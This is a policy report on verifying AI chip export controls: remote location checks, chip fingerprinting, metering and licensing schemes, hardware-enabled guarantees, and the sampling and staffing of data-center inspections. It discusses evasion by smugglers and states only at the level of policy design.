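Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the method worked on H100 chips in a demonstration that used ordinary servers rented from Google's cloud service as landmarks. This suggests that a verifier would not have to build its own network. The demonstration is weaker evidence about security, because a test on willing participants' chips does not show how well the method works when a chip's holder tries to mislead the verifier.

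IAPS estimated in 2024 that a purely software-based scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer attributes a much higher estimate to IAPS, of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each. The two figures cannot describe the same network, because at that rate $1 million would pay for only ten servers over four years, which might cover a few smuggling routes but not the world. According to AI Frontiers, fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, and a network aimed at countries with a smuggling problem could be smaller.

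Even the highest figure, $12.5 million, is modest. It would buy 500 H100s at $25,000 each, while Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers moved 466,000 chips into China in two years. Neither cost estimate appears to include the people who would investigate suspicious results, and BIS is short of investigators.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's tool for this purpose, Fleet Intelligence, began as a maintenance product. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional, customer-installed service and stressed that its chips had no hardware tracking technology. At about the same time, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country a chip was in.

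The customer installs a small program on each server. It reports power draw, temperature, utilization, memory and network performance, and errors to a service that Nvidia runs. The program only reads data and cannot change a chip's settings, and Nvidia publishes its source code so that customers can inspect it. Once a day, or on demand, the service also runs the attestation described above. Nvidia does not charge for the program or the service.

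The tool's value for export enforcement depends on how it establishes location. Nvidia's technical introduction explains the identity check step by step but gives no method for measuring distance. It describes a display that groups machines by the physical site or cloud location the customer enrolled them under. An auditor would need to know whether a reported location came from measured delays or from the customer's entry, because a dishonest operator could enter the licensed address.

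On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some neoclouds outside the United States, which will have to use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Neoclouds are specialist companies, other than the large general cloud providers, that rent out AI chips. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

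Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 data center chips. That is ten times the fleet in the running example, but about a fifth of the number that Epoch AI estimates smugglers took to China in 2024 and 2025. Most of the covered chips belong to customers who volunteered, which a smuggler would be unlikely to do.

Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not said when the new requirement starts, which chip generations it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* also found no penalties. Nvidia could presumably stop supplying a company that refuses, but that would not recover the chips the company already has.

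Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, but it offers attestation only for the two newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The operator of 10,000 H100s could install the program and report on every machine without giving BIS cryptographic proof that any of them was genuine. The H100 hardware can supply that proof, as Intel's service shows, so Nvidia may be able to add H100 attestation through software. The requirement would also not apply to the operator if it used all the chips itself, since it would then not be a cloud company.

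### When no reply arrives

A remote check works only on a chip that is switched on and connected. IAPS wrote in 2026 that the method gives little information during shipping and storage, before installation. This is a serious gap, because smugglers often divert chips in transit, and a server that never reaches its declared data center may never send a first reply.

Later on, a missing reply has many possible causes. The machine may have failed, the operator may have turned it off to save power, or the data center may keep its machines off the internet for security (an air gap). The chip may also be on its way to another country, and a smuggler has no reason to connect it to the verifier's server. The verifier cannot tell these cases apart from the missing reply alone.

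The number of chips that fail to reply, and how long they go without replying, can help distinguish diversion from routine repairs. Suppose that 1% of the 10,000 chips are out of service on an ordinary day. If the operator shipped out 2,000 chips, the number of missing replies would jump from about 100 to about 2,100, far more than routine repairs would explain. If it shipped out 50, the change might go unnoticed at first, but after a few weeks those 50 would stand out because chips under repair would have returned to service.

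A workable rule must therefore set how long a chip may go without replying before the operator has to explain. A short limit would produce many false alarms, and a long one would give smugglers more time. Under a 30-day limit, all the servers that prosecutors say reached China in the busiest weeks of the Super Micro scheme could have arrived before the first deadline passed. The check would still have directed investigators to the site months before prosecutors filed charges.

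IAPS recommends using delay checks first, then a video or on-site inspection if something looks wrong. Air-gapped sites would need inspections from the start. The CAIS Action Fund points out that the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make chipmakers track advanced chips, accepts on-site audits or certain company certifications as alternatives.

### Keeping the key secret

Identity and location checks are reliable only if only the chip has its private key. If somebody copied the key, another device at the licensed data center could sign challenges in the chip's place. The verifier would then receive valid replies with the right delay while the real chip ran somewhere else.

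How likely this is depends on who holds the chip. AI Frontiers notes that removing the key would take highly specialized tools, but that this might not deter a motivated actor. Because each chip has its own key, a smuggler with 2,000 chips would have to repeat the work for each one, unless it found a flaw common to all of them. That is probably too much trouble for an ordinary reseller, but it might not be for a state that controls the building and has its own chip laboratories.

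Tee and Happel (2026) start from this risk in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. They note that Nvidia did not design its confidential computing system, the security features that perform attestation, to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. Network-based location checks have a similar weakness. AI Frontiers reports that someone could delay a chip's replies to obscure its location, although this would widen the area where the chip might be and could itself arouse suspicion.

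IAPS concluded that sophisticated and determined adversaries could probably get around a delay-based scheme. It still recommended adopting one, comparing it to an email spam filter, which stops most unwanted messages but not all. The comparison seems reasonable for the known smuggling cases, in which front companies and resellers falsified labels and paperwork. It is less reassuring for an agreement between rival states, where the likely cheat would be a government.

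### Fingerprints as a remedy

Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by physical differences that arise in manufacture, so that there is no stored key to copy. These differences exist even between chips of the same model, and some affect the timing of a chip's operations. In their method, many parts of a chip race to add one to a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip and is recorded as a fingerprint.

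The manufacturer would record each chip's fingerprints before sale. Later, a landmark would send the chip a random starting number, called a seed, which changes the race. The chip would run the race and return the resulting fingerprint, and the landmark would compare it with the record and measure the delay. Each seed gives a different fingerprint, so an old answer would not work for a new seed.

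The researchers tested the method on 24 rented Nvidia H200 chips. They ran it ten times with each of two seeds on every chip, for 480 runs. For each chip and seed, they used eight runs as the record and tried to match the other two against it. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match of two runs, they identified every chip correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

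These are good results for a first attempt, but 24 chips is a small sample. The method had to tell each chip from 23 others, but in a registry of the 10,000-chip licensed fleet it would have to tell each from 9,999 others. Even if accuracy did not fall at that scale, an error rate of 1.2% would misidentify about 120 chips in each round of single runs. The interval for paired runs is consistent with up to 150 errors. More runs per chip would reduce the number of errors. Tee and Happel have also not yet shown that a fingerprint stays the same after transport, restarts or changes in temperature.

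Timing is a harder problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which the landmark has to subtract from the total delay to find the travel time. The gap between a reply from 300 km away and one from Shenzhen is about 23 ms, or 0.8% of the run. If the run time varied by that much, or if someone finished the calculation slightly faster, the location check would fail. The paper acknowledges the problem but gives no measurement of the variation. It also leaves open whether an adversary could simulate a chip well enough to produce its fingerprint without having the chip.

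Tee and Happel suggest developing many different fingerprinting methods, so that an adversary who had beaten the known ones would still risk being caught by a new one. Their work strengthens the case for testing location checks against chip holders who want to cheat, but it does not yet offer a replacement for keys.

### Is the technology ready?

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It said it could not support mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that rushing complex and costly security features into law could undermine trust in American chips (SIA, 2026). Nvidia is a member, and a former congressional aide called it the bill's biggest opponent, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access*.

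Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and co-sponsor of the bill, gives a different account of what Nvidia says in private. Infobae reports that he told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that of course they could meet the bill's anti-smuggling requirements, but had never put this in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account or respond to requests for comment, and Foster has an interest in showing that his bill is practical.

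His account is also less specific than it seems. The bill would accept site inspections and sworn company statements as well as signals from the chip, so Nvidia may have meant that it could comply without any on-chip check. This flexibility also weakens the SIA's objection, which treats the bill as a mandate for on-chip mechanisms.

Remote location checks appear feasible when a chip's owner cooperates. According to AI Frontiers and the CAIS Action Fund, Nvidia has acknowledged that a system sending limited data on a chip's location and configuration would be "technically feasible to develop". Reuters reported in May 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google already tracked the location of its own AI chips and others in its data centers. In November 2026, Nvidia ordered foreign neoclouds to use its tracking software.

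The criticism that location checks are untested is stronger, at least where the chip's owner is hostile. Google controls its own buildings and has no reason to deceive itself, and Fleet Intelligence has run mainly for customers who wanted it. IAPS and the fingerprinting researchers favor location checks but agree that a capable adversary might defeat them. Whether that justifies delay depends on what the checks are for, since a check that only well-funded states could beat would still make smuggling harder for the resellers and front companies behind the known cases.

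The two sides also differ over how long the work would take. Transformer reports that the bill would allow 180 days after enactment, while changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years. IAPS estimates that location checks could be ready in as little as six months, because the key is already in the chip and the rest is software. The work would take the longer time if lawmakers required hardware that resists physical attack.

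Trade groups including the SIA have asked Congress to have the industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, evaluate the methods jointly before it imposes a requirement. The letter's signatories, including CCIA, a computer and communications trade association, warn that untested mandates could cost too much and still fail. The CAIS Action Fund calls this a trap, arguing that the groups oppose deployment and then cite the lack of it as a reason to wait. Nvidia's new requirement could provide some of the missing data, such as how many chips miss a daily check and how often a slow network causes a false alarm. To learn whether the checks withstand deliberate cheating, NIST or someone else would have to give a skilled team the chips and ask it to defeat the checks.

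## Chip features that report or limit use

A chip can pass an identity and location check while working for a barred customer or running a forbidden job. Researchers have therefore proposed features that would measure a chip's work, certify what it ran, or stop it from working without permission. Some build on security functions that AI chips already have, but most exist only as designs.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the readiness of 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce compute rules, including several outside the chip, such as inspections. The four-point scale is adapted from technology readiness levels, a nine-step measure of how close an invention is to practical use:

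- Currently deployable (levels 7 to 9) means that a production system or a functional prototype exists.
- Near-term (levels 4 to 6) means that the work left is engineering rather than fundamental research.
- Requires R&D (levels 2 and 3) means that the idea is technically plausible but has no working prototype.
- Speculative (level 1) means that nobody has set out a clear way to build it.

The ratings are one researcher's reading of the published literature. Ansari chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed and notes that private or classified work may be further along.

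### Metering use

Nvidia's H100 already tracks its operations, memory traffic and power draw, mainly to help engineers debug software. For a total to serve as evidence, the chip would sign it with its private key. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, call this compute accounting. The operator only has to run its ordinary work, and the authority receives a signed total showing how much each chip was used.

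A meter could measure arithmetic operations, energy use, data moved to memory, or clock cycles, which are the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. Clock cycles are easy to count and relatively hard to tamper with, but they measure computation only indirectly, since a badly organized job uses more cycles for the same result.

The total number of operations each chip performed does not show how the work was divided among models. At a third of peak speed, the licensed fleet of 10,000 H100s would perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in three months. The operator's customers might have trained one model well above the EU threshold of 10^25 operations, or five models at half the threshold each. To tell these apart, the authority would also need to know which chips worked together on which job.

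Ansari rates on-chip metering as requiring R&D. The existing counters are the cheapest starting point, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against a hostile owner because firmware can access them and Nvidia did not design them to resist tampering.

### Renewable licenses

A meter can also control a chip. Under offline licensing, a chip works at full speed only while it holds a valid digital license, which is a signed file and has nothing to do with an export license. O'Gara and colleagues describe a system that would work in four steps:

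1. The issuer, which could be a regulator or the chipmaker, signs a license that allows one named chip to do a set amount of work.
2. The chip checks the signature against a public key in memory that nobody can alter. It also checks that the license names this chip and is newer than the last one it used.
3. The meter subtracts the chip's work from the allowance.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until the operator loads a new license.

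In one scheme from researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, an unlicensed chip would drop to 1% of its normal performance. Intel On Demand, which sells licenses that unlock extra functions on Intel chips, is a commercial precedent.

The size of each license determines how long a diverted chip stays useful. An H100 running at full speed for 30 days performs about 2.6 × 10^21 operations. If the operator loaded licenses of that size and then immediately diverted 2,000 chips, those chips could still perform about 5 × 10^24 operations in total, half the EU threshold. Weekly licenses would cut this to about 1.2 × 10^24, but the operator would have to load 10,000 new ones every week.

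An authority that relies on licensing alone knows which chips received licenses and the most work they could have done, but not who used them or for what. An operator that had secretly moved its chips could keep requesting licenses for them, so the issuer would need a separate reason to refuse, such as a failed location check. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests renewing a license only after auditors have received evidence that the chip's recent use complied with the rules. According to CNAS, regular renewal would also let the issuer require owners to install security updates.

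The most detailed hardware design, by James Petrie, would scatter thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of essential circuitry. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari thinks the transistor allowance looks tight once designers add protection against physical attacks, and rates such off-switches as requiring R&D. Petrie and Aarne think a firmware update, written or approved by the chipmaker, might add a simpler form of licensing to existing chips.

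Ansari rates remote shutdown as speculative because countries that import chips would object to giving a foreign government that power. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest a milder version for agreements between states. A few chips owned by the state under inspection would approve its licenses, and the other side would monitor all communication with those chips. It would know how much work the licenses allowed but could not block it.

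### Limits on linking chips

Developers train the largest models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. A chip that cannot exchange data quickly with many others is much less useful for this training, though it can still handle smaller jobs. An authority could therefore allow the sale of powerful chips but limit how many can work together.

O'Gara and colleagues describe two designs for limiting connections between chips. In a fixed set, the supplier groups chips into pods, and each chip can exchange data at high speed only within its pod. One proposal, which grew out of a BIS request for public comment, would hold traffic outside the pod below 1 gigabyte per second. With an adjustable cap, each chip would check the cryptographic identity of any chip that tried to connect and accept connections only up to a set number, which the regulator could later change.

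With either design, the authority would know the largest cluster an owner could have built, provided the limit held. That is partial evidence of what the owner is running, since it rules out the biggest training jobs, but it does not show a chip's location, owner or user. The limit could also interfere with ordinary maintenance, because chips in large clusters fail regularly and an operator with a fixed set of chips would need an authorized way to replace them.

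New training methods weaken the case for these limits. A model with 10 billion parameters takes up about 20 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so sending a full set of updates at 1 gigabyte per second takes 20 seconds. That delay would severely slow a training run that exchanged updates every second, but it would hardly matter if exchanges were infrequent. INTELLECT-1, for example, was trained at widely separated sites that synchronized every 38 minutes. Developers have used such methods for models of up to 10 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether they can scale to the largest training runs.

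Ansari rates limits built into the chip as speculative and limits imposed by outside network equipment as near-term. O'Gara and colleagues expect training spread across many sites to be less of a problem for licensing and location checks, which apply to each chip separately.

### Attesting to code and data

Nvidia already offers attestation, a signed statement that confirms a chip's identity and configuration. Workload attestation would extend that statement to the job the chip is running. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change.

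The developer loads its code, data and model into this area. The chip computes a hash of each (a short string that changes if anyone alters the original), runs the job, and signs a certificate that lists the hashes and the result. An authority could use the certificate to confirm that a particular model came from particular code and data, or that a safety test produced a particular score, without seeing any of the files.

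Reporting a hash of the program a chip has run is the most direct way to show what an operator runs, but the hash is of little use until someone trusted has examined the file it was computed from. For example, an operator that claimed the US exemption for commercial recommender systems could prove that its chips had run a certain program, but the authority would still need an auditor to confirm that the program was a recommender system.

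It is harder to ensure that certificates cover every job, because an operator could present those for its lawful jobs and withhold the others. Baker and colleagues think that secure boot, which lets a chip start only with firmware signed by its maker, might make the chip produce a certificate for every job. They say that a limited version of workload certificates has already been developed and is open source, but that a verifier would still struggle to identify models and data that an operator had deliberately disguised.

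Scale is another limit. In April 2025, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues wrote in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the protected environments on AI chips did not yet support jobs spread over several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Ansari rates workload attestation as requiring research and development.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

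A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) would combine these functions in one device that can accept new rules after sale. In the design Petrie and colleagues describe, a sealed enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a small second computer called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can record, encrypt or block them. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

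The guarantee processor takes in the workload and a set of agreed rules. The rules might require a license for jobs above a certain size, or a safety test during a large training run. Processors in different machines can authenticate one another and combine their records, which would help show which chips worked on the same job. A developer could then prove that it had trained a model with fewer than a stated number of operations, without revealing the exact figure. Depending on the rules, a FlexHEG could help determine where a chip is, how much it is used and what it runs.

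The chip's owner alone could have the power to change the rules or, at the other extreme, a set number of states in a group would have to approve each change. The device might also stop working unless its owner installed an update about every three months. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, foresaw that governments could use compulsory updates to impose increasingly strict rules. They suggested that owners could always return to a permanently approved basic version, which might limit only cluster size.

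Their 2024 design centered on devices that enforce rules automatically. By 2025 they had made enforcement optional and considered fully automatic on-device checking unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see it as violating their sovereignty.

How strong the enclosure must be depends on what the device is for. Petrie and Aarne argue that if the device only has to verify past use, it is enough that tampering with many devices would leave visible traces. If it has to guarantee that future use follows the rules, it must disable the chip before an attacker can get around them, since traces will not deter an attacker who no longer cares about being caught.

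Petrie and Aarne suggest, as a rough guide, that developers would accept an added cost of 1% to 2% in typical conditions, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with high-level political support. For the $250 million licensed fleet, that would be $2.5 million to $5 million, $12.5 million and $50 million, respectively. These figures are targets, because nobody has yet built a FlexHEG that meets the full security requirements. Ansari rates FlexHEGs as requiring R&D and adds that nobody has published how much performance a chip loses when all its traffic passes through a second processor.

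### How long development would take

| Feature | What the authority would learn | Question it helps answer | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage metering | Amount of work each chip has done | How much | Requires R&D |
| Renewable license | The most work each chip was allowed to do | How much | Requires R&D (hardware version) |
| Interconnect limit | Largest cluster the owner could have built | What runs, in part | Speculative on the chip; near-term in outside equipment |
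| Workload attestation | Code and data behind a result | What runs | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Whatever claims the rules call for | Where, how much, what runs | Requires R&D |

None of these features establishes who owns a chip or which customer is using it, so the authority would still depend on company records and customer checks.

Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip features, and that the features would need another 4 years to spread widely enough. If work began in January 2027, the features would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari estimates that the concentration of advanced chipmaking in a few companies, which lets governments demand such features at all, could erode by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions or 2036 on optimistic ones. On the pessimistic assumptions,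 even the fastest program would finish after the concentration had eroded.

Petrie and Aarne estimate a similar range using a different method. They allow 1 to 4 years to add FlexHEG hardware to all leading chip designs. Using Epoch AI data, they estimate that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a chipmaker starts work. Adding parts, firmware or software to existing chips would be quicker, but the firmware and software would rely on the chips' existing, limited security.

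### The dispute over on-chip security

The main argument for verification inside the chip is that the computation happens there. On-chip features can record the code, data and operations directly, while an inspector using a power meter or network monitor has to infer the work from outward signs. Baker and colleagues accept this argument and expect that on-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margins of error, but they doubt that a state could soon rely on security features in chips that a rival state owns.

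Their paper, subtitled *Six Layers of Verification*, draws on 18 interviews with experts and lists several reasons for doubt:

- Security features have often failed. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's systems for protecting data in use and verifying a chip's integrity. Some products have improved, and breaking into iPhones is much harder than it was a decade ago.
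- Security competes with speed. The same chip has to run AI and verify it, so better protection may slow the chip or delay its release.
- The verifier may not trust the supply chain. In an agreement between the United States and China, each side's chips might come from designers and factories that the other distrusts.
- Flaws can be permanent. Manufacturers can correct some firmware after sale but usually cannot repair a fault in the silicon.

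Replacing chips would be the largest expense. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data center chips in 2023. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, or $100 billion at the $25,000 assumed for the licensed fleet. Owners replace their chips every few years anyway, so they would spend much of this money later. The extra cost comes from replacing chips early, and it would be highest if someone found a flaw soon after a large purchase.

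Baker and colleagues see better near-term prospects in methods that work outside the chip. Monitoring devices attached to AI chips could work with hardware already in use. The devices' makers could design them for security alone and buy parts from suppliers that both sides trust. Whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work could gather evidence from staff with little new technology. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors to GPT-4, which suggests how many people might have to keep quiet about a large violation.

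These alternatives also have weaknesses. Outside measurements are imprecise, so they suit agreements that can tolerate some undeclared use. The most capable network monitors would require redesigned equipment close to the chip, and full coverage might take millions of devices. Whistleblowing and interviews may fail if a state involves only a small group of loyal people.

The two sides' positions overlap. Baker and colleagues keep on-chip features as one of their six layers and suggest that states could start with methods that are closer to ready and add these features later. They also class FlexHEGs as network monitors outside the chip, because the guarantee processor can be a separate part. Petrie and Aarne favor a version that replaces a server's network card, so that the verifier would not have to trust the AI chip's internal workings. Petrie and colleagues concede that early FlexHEGs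 may have to compromise on security.

The remaining dispute is mostly about how far to trust existing chips. As with location checks, that depends on whether the opponent is a company or a rival state. Ansari considers it implausibly expensive, even for a state, to open and alter thousands of chips one by one. A secret change at the factory would be a more serious threat because it could affect a whole production run.

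### Chips already in use

Chips already built without these hardware features, such as the 10,000 H100s in the running example, would need firmware updates or added devices to report or limit their use for the rest of their working lives. O'Gara and colleagues warn that every year of delay adds to the number of such chips.

A calculation shows how quickly coverage could grow. Suppose that 4 million older chips are in use when chips with the new features go on sale. Owners retire 800,000 of these older chips each year, so none remain in use after five years. All new chips have the features, and none are retired within that time.

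covered share = new chips ÷ (new chips + older chips still in use)

| Years after the new chips go on sale | Older chips still in use | Covered share if 1 million new chips sell each year | Covered share if 4 million sell each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 million | 24% | 56% |
| 2 | 2.4 million | 45% | 77% |
| 3 | 1.6 million | 65% | 88% |
| 4 | 0.8 million | 83% | 95% |
| 5 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

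Rapid sales raise the share of chips covered much faster, but they do not remove older chips. After three years, 88% of chips would be covered and 1.6 million older chips would remain, 160 times the number in the licensed fleet. Coverage would rise faster measured by computing power than by number of chips, because each newer chip does more work.

The table also makes the policy look more effective than it would be. It starts when the new chips go on sale, but sellers would keep shipping older designs while engineers developed the features. At 4 million sales a year, a two-year delay would raise the starting stock from 4 million to 10.4 million. Owners who wanted to avoid the rules would also have a reason to keep their older chips running past the usual retirement age.

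The calculation also assumes that every manufacturer takes part. If a fifth of new chips came from companies outside the scheme, such as Huawei, coverage could never rise above 80%.

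## Inspecting data centers

An inspector inside a data center can count chips of any age and from any maker, including the older Nvidia models and Huawei chips that new on-chip features would miss. Inspections need no new hardware, but they take a lot of staff time, and inspectors need permission to enter.

### How an inspection runs

BIS inspects exported goods through two kinds of end-use checks, according to an audit by the Commerce Department's inspector general (Commerce OIG, 2026). In a pre-license check, an officer visits the buyer before shipment. In a post-shipment verification, an officer looks for the goods after delivery. For the licensed fleet of 10,000 chips, a pre-license check could show whether the operator is a real business and whether its building can supply the 7 megawatts the chips need, not counting cooling. An officer could find the chips only during a post-shipment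 verification.

American officials have no police powers in another country, so they need the operator's consent and usually the host government's. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) separates inspections, which depend on access, from methods that a state can use alone. BIS can make access a condition of the export license. An operator that then refuses a visit risks being put on the Unverified List and losing future shipments, although these threats may have little effect if the host state itself keeps inspectors out.

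Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, a proposal published by IAPS, treats random on-site visits as the basic gold standard. The inspector compares the number of servers with the number expected, then picks a few at random for closer inspection. At the licensed site, a visit might run like this:

1. The inspector gets the serial numbers of the delivered chips from the server maker, so that the operator does not control the list.
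2. The inspector announces the visit, or arrives without notice if the license allows it.
3. On site, the inspector counts the servers, which should number 1,250.
4. The inspector selects chips at random from the list, finds them, and asks each to sign a new challenge with its private key.
5. The inspector compares any gaps with repair logs, shipping papers and the operator's inventory, and may also ask for customer contracts.
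6. The operator explains whatever remains unresolved, and BIS decides whether to open an investigation.

The last step matters because a failed check could expose an operator with untidy records to the same penalties as a smuggler. According to findings in a House bill on export enforcement, reproduced by Congress.wiki, inconclusive or failed checks can lead BIS to put companies on watch lists by mistake, deny them export privileges or begin criminal proceedings.

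### How many chips to check

Testing all 10,000 chips would be slow, so an inspector would test a random sample. If a share f of the chips is missing, each chip the inspector picks has a chance of 1 − f of being there. The chance that all n chips in the sample are there is (1 − f)^n, which gives:

chance of noticing = 1 − (1 − f)^n

For a 95% chance, n is roughly 3 divided by f.

| Missing chips out of 10,000 | Share missing (f) | Chance of noticing with 59 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
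|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20% | Over 99.9% | 14 |
| 500 | 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 100 | 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 26% | 598 |

An inspector who never picks the same chip twice needs slightly fewer checks, 294 instead of 299 for 100 missing chips. The number depends on the share missing and hardly at all on the size of the fleet. At a site with 100,000 chips, 299 checks would still give a 95% chance of detecting a 1% loss, but that loss would be 1,000 chips. The inspector should also spread the sample across many servers. A smuggler would probably remove whole servers, so testing all eight chips in one server reveals little more than testing one of them.

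The formula is accurate only if a check always exposes a missing chip. If an operator replaced 500 chips with replicas and half of the replicas passed the check, 59 checks would give a 78% chance of detecting the substitution instead of 95%. If the inspector only read labels, as the auditors in the Super Micro case allegedly did, convincing replicas might all pass.

Chips missing for innocent reasons also cause false alarms. If 1% of the chips are normally away for repair, a sample of 59 has a 45% chance of including at least one of them. A single missing chip is therefore weak evidence of diversion, and the inspector would have to trace it to a repair shop or come back later to see whether it had returned.

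Sampling also depends on a complete list. If an operator has sold 2,000 of its 10,000 chips and lists only the other 8,000, every chip the inspector looks for will be there. A list from the server maker solves this problem for chips sold to the operator, but not for chips that reached the site by another route. Sampling at a declared site cannot reveal an undeclared data center.

### Why notice matters

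An operator that knows when the inspector is coming could borrow chips to stand in for missing ones, install replicas, or pause a barred customer's job until the visit is over. Fixed inspection dates also give operators time to prepare. If inspectors come every January and July, an operator can rent to a barred customer in February and stop in June.

Surprise inspections help most against violations that an operator can quickly undo. Chips that have gone to China for good will still be missing at the next visit even if the operator expects it, unless replicas have replaced them. Even surprise visits need to be frequent to catch short violations. If an inspector comes at random times, twice a year on average, the chance of a visit in any given 30 days is only about 15%.

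The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories" among the security mechanisms it accepts. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, objects that this wording does not require random or short-notice visits, whereas nuclear inspectors make both random and scheduled visits.

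The objection is right about the wording, but "periodic" does not forbid surprise visits, as Rehman acknowledges. The Commerce Department would choose which mechanisms to require and could specify unannounced audits in its rules. It could also require no audits, because the bill lists them as one of about four options. The committee's text gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the first requirements, compared with 180 days in the 2025 version. The text also permits the department to record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip, but does not require it to. Without such a record, inspectors would have to assemble the list of chips for each visit from company files.

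House and Senate leaders have agreed to include the act in the final version of the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's Bloomberg report, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Her sources said the text had changed little. As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not yet passed the bill.

### Who does the inspecting

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Of these, 1,786 were post-shipment verifications and only 54 were pre-license checks. BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar year 2025, or roughly 565 for every pre-license check. These figures cover all kinds of controlled goods, and Grunewald thinks BIS makes very few routine checks on AI chips.

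Export control officers, whom BIS stations at US embassies and consulates, did about 88% of the checks. BIS had 12 of these officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), which works out at about 135 checks each for the year. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that the agency had 25 enforcement officials overseas, whom Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* identifies as export control officers. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) described enforcement resources as "spread too thin" and asked for money to raise the number to 65.

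Other staff do the remaining checks. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reviewed checks on firearms exports that were done by employees of the International Trade Administration, another Commerce agency. It found that BIS had given them no guidance and so could not be reasonably sure that they were qualified and impartial. Checking AI chips would take more technical knowledge than checking firearms, since an inspector has to tell a working server from a replica.

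Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if inspectors visited larger sites more often. A simple model gives the same result. In it, a million chips are spread evenly over 140 sites, inspectors pick a site at random for each of the 70 monthly visits, with repeats allowed, and every visit exposes any missing chip. Each site then receives an average of three visits in six months and has about a 5% chance of receiving none.

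That is 840 inspections a year, nearly half of all the end-use checks BIS made in 2025. If 2 million controlled chips were abroad, inspecting them at this rate would take about 1,680 visits a year, almost as many as BIS now makes for all goods. The 25 officers would each cover about 11 AI sites on top of their other work, and more if the chips were spread over smaller data centers.

Grunewald proposes that BIS accredit private audit firms and approve their plans, and that importers of certain goods have to hire one. Candidates include large accounting firms, testing companies such as SGS and TÜV, and chip manufacturers. Grunewald puts the cost at about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or roughly $3,000 a visit, and estimates, with high uncertainty, that BIS would need 6 to 14 staff to run the program. According to IAPS, no accreditation system existed as of July 2026.

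An auditor hired by the importer has a reason to keep its client happy. Grunewald would let BIS penalize an auditor that failed to carry out its approved plan, but an auditor could follow the plan and still deliberately overlook a violation. Audits by the seller, such as those Nvidia has promised for its cloud customers, have a similar flaw, because the seller wants more orders.

A remote video walk-through is cheaper than a visit. The auditor watches a live feed and tells someone on site where to point the camera, so the operator cannot choose which rooms to show. IAPS warns that an operator could still stage the scene or use AI to generate the video. Requiring the chips on screen to sign new challenges would make that harder, but the signatures would not prove that the chips were in the room shown.

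### What an inspector cannot see

Nuclear inspectors can weigh enriched uranium, and dust wiped from a surface can show that uranium was there even after someone has removed it. Computation leaves no such physical trace, so an H100 that spent last month training a forbidden model looks the same as one that recommended films. The data center may have logs of the work, but the operator keeps them and can change them.

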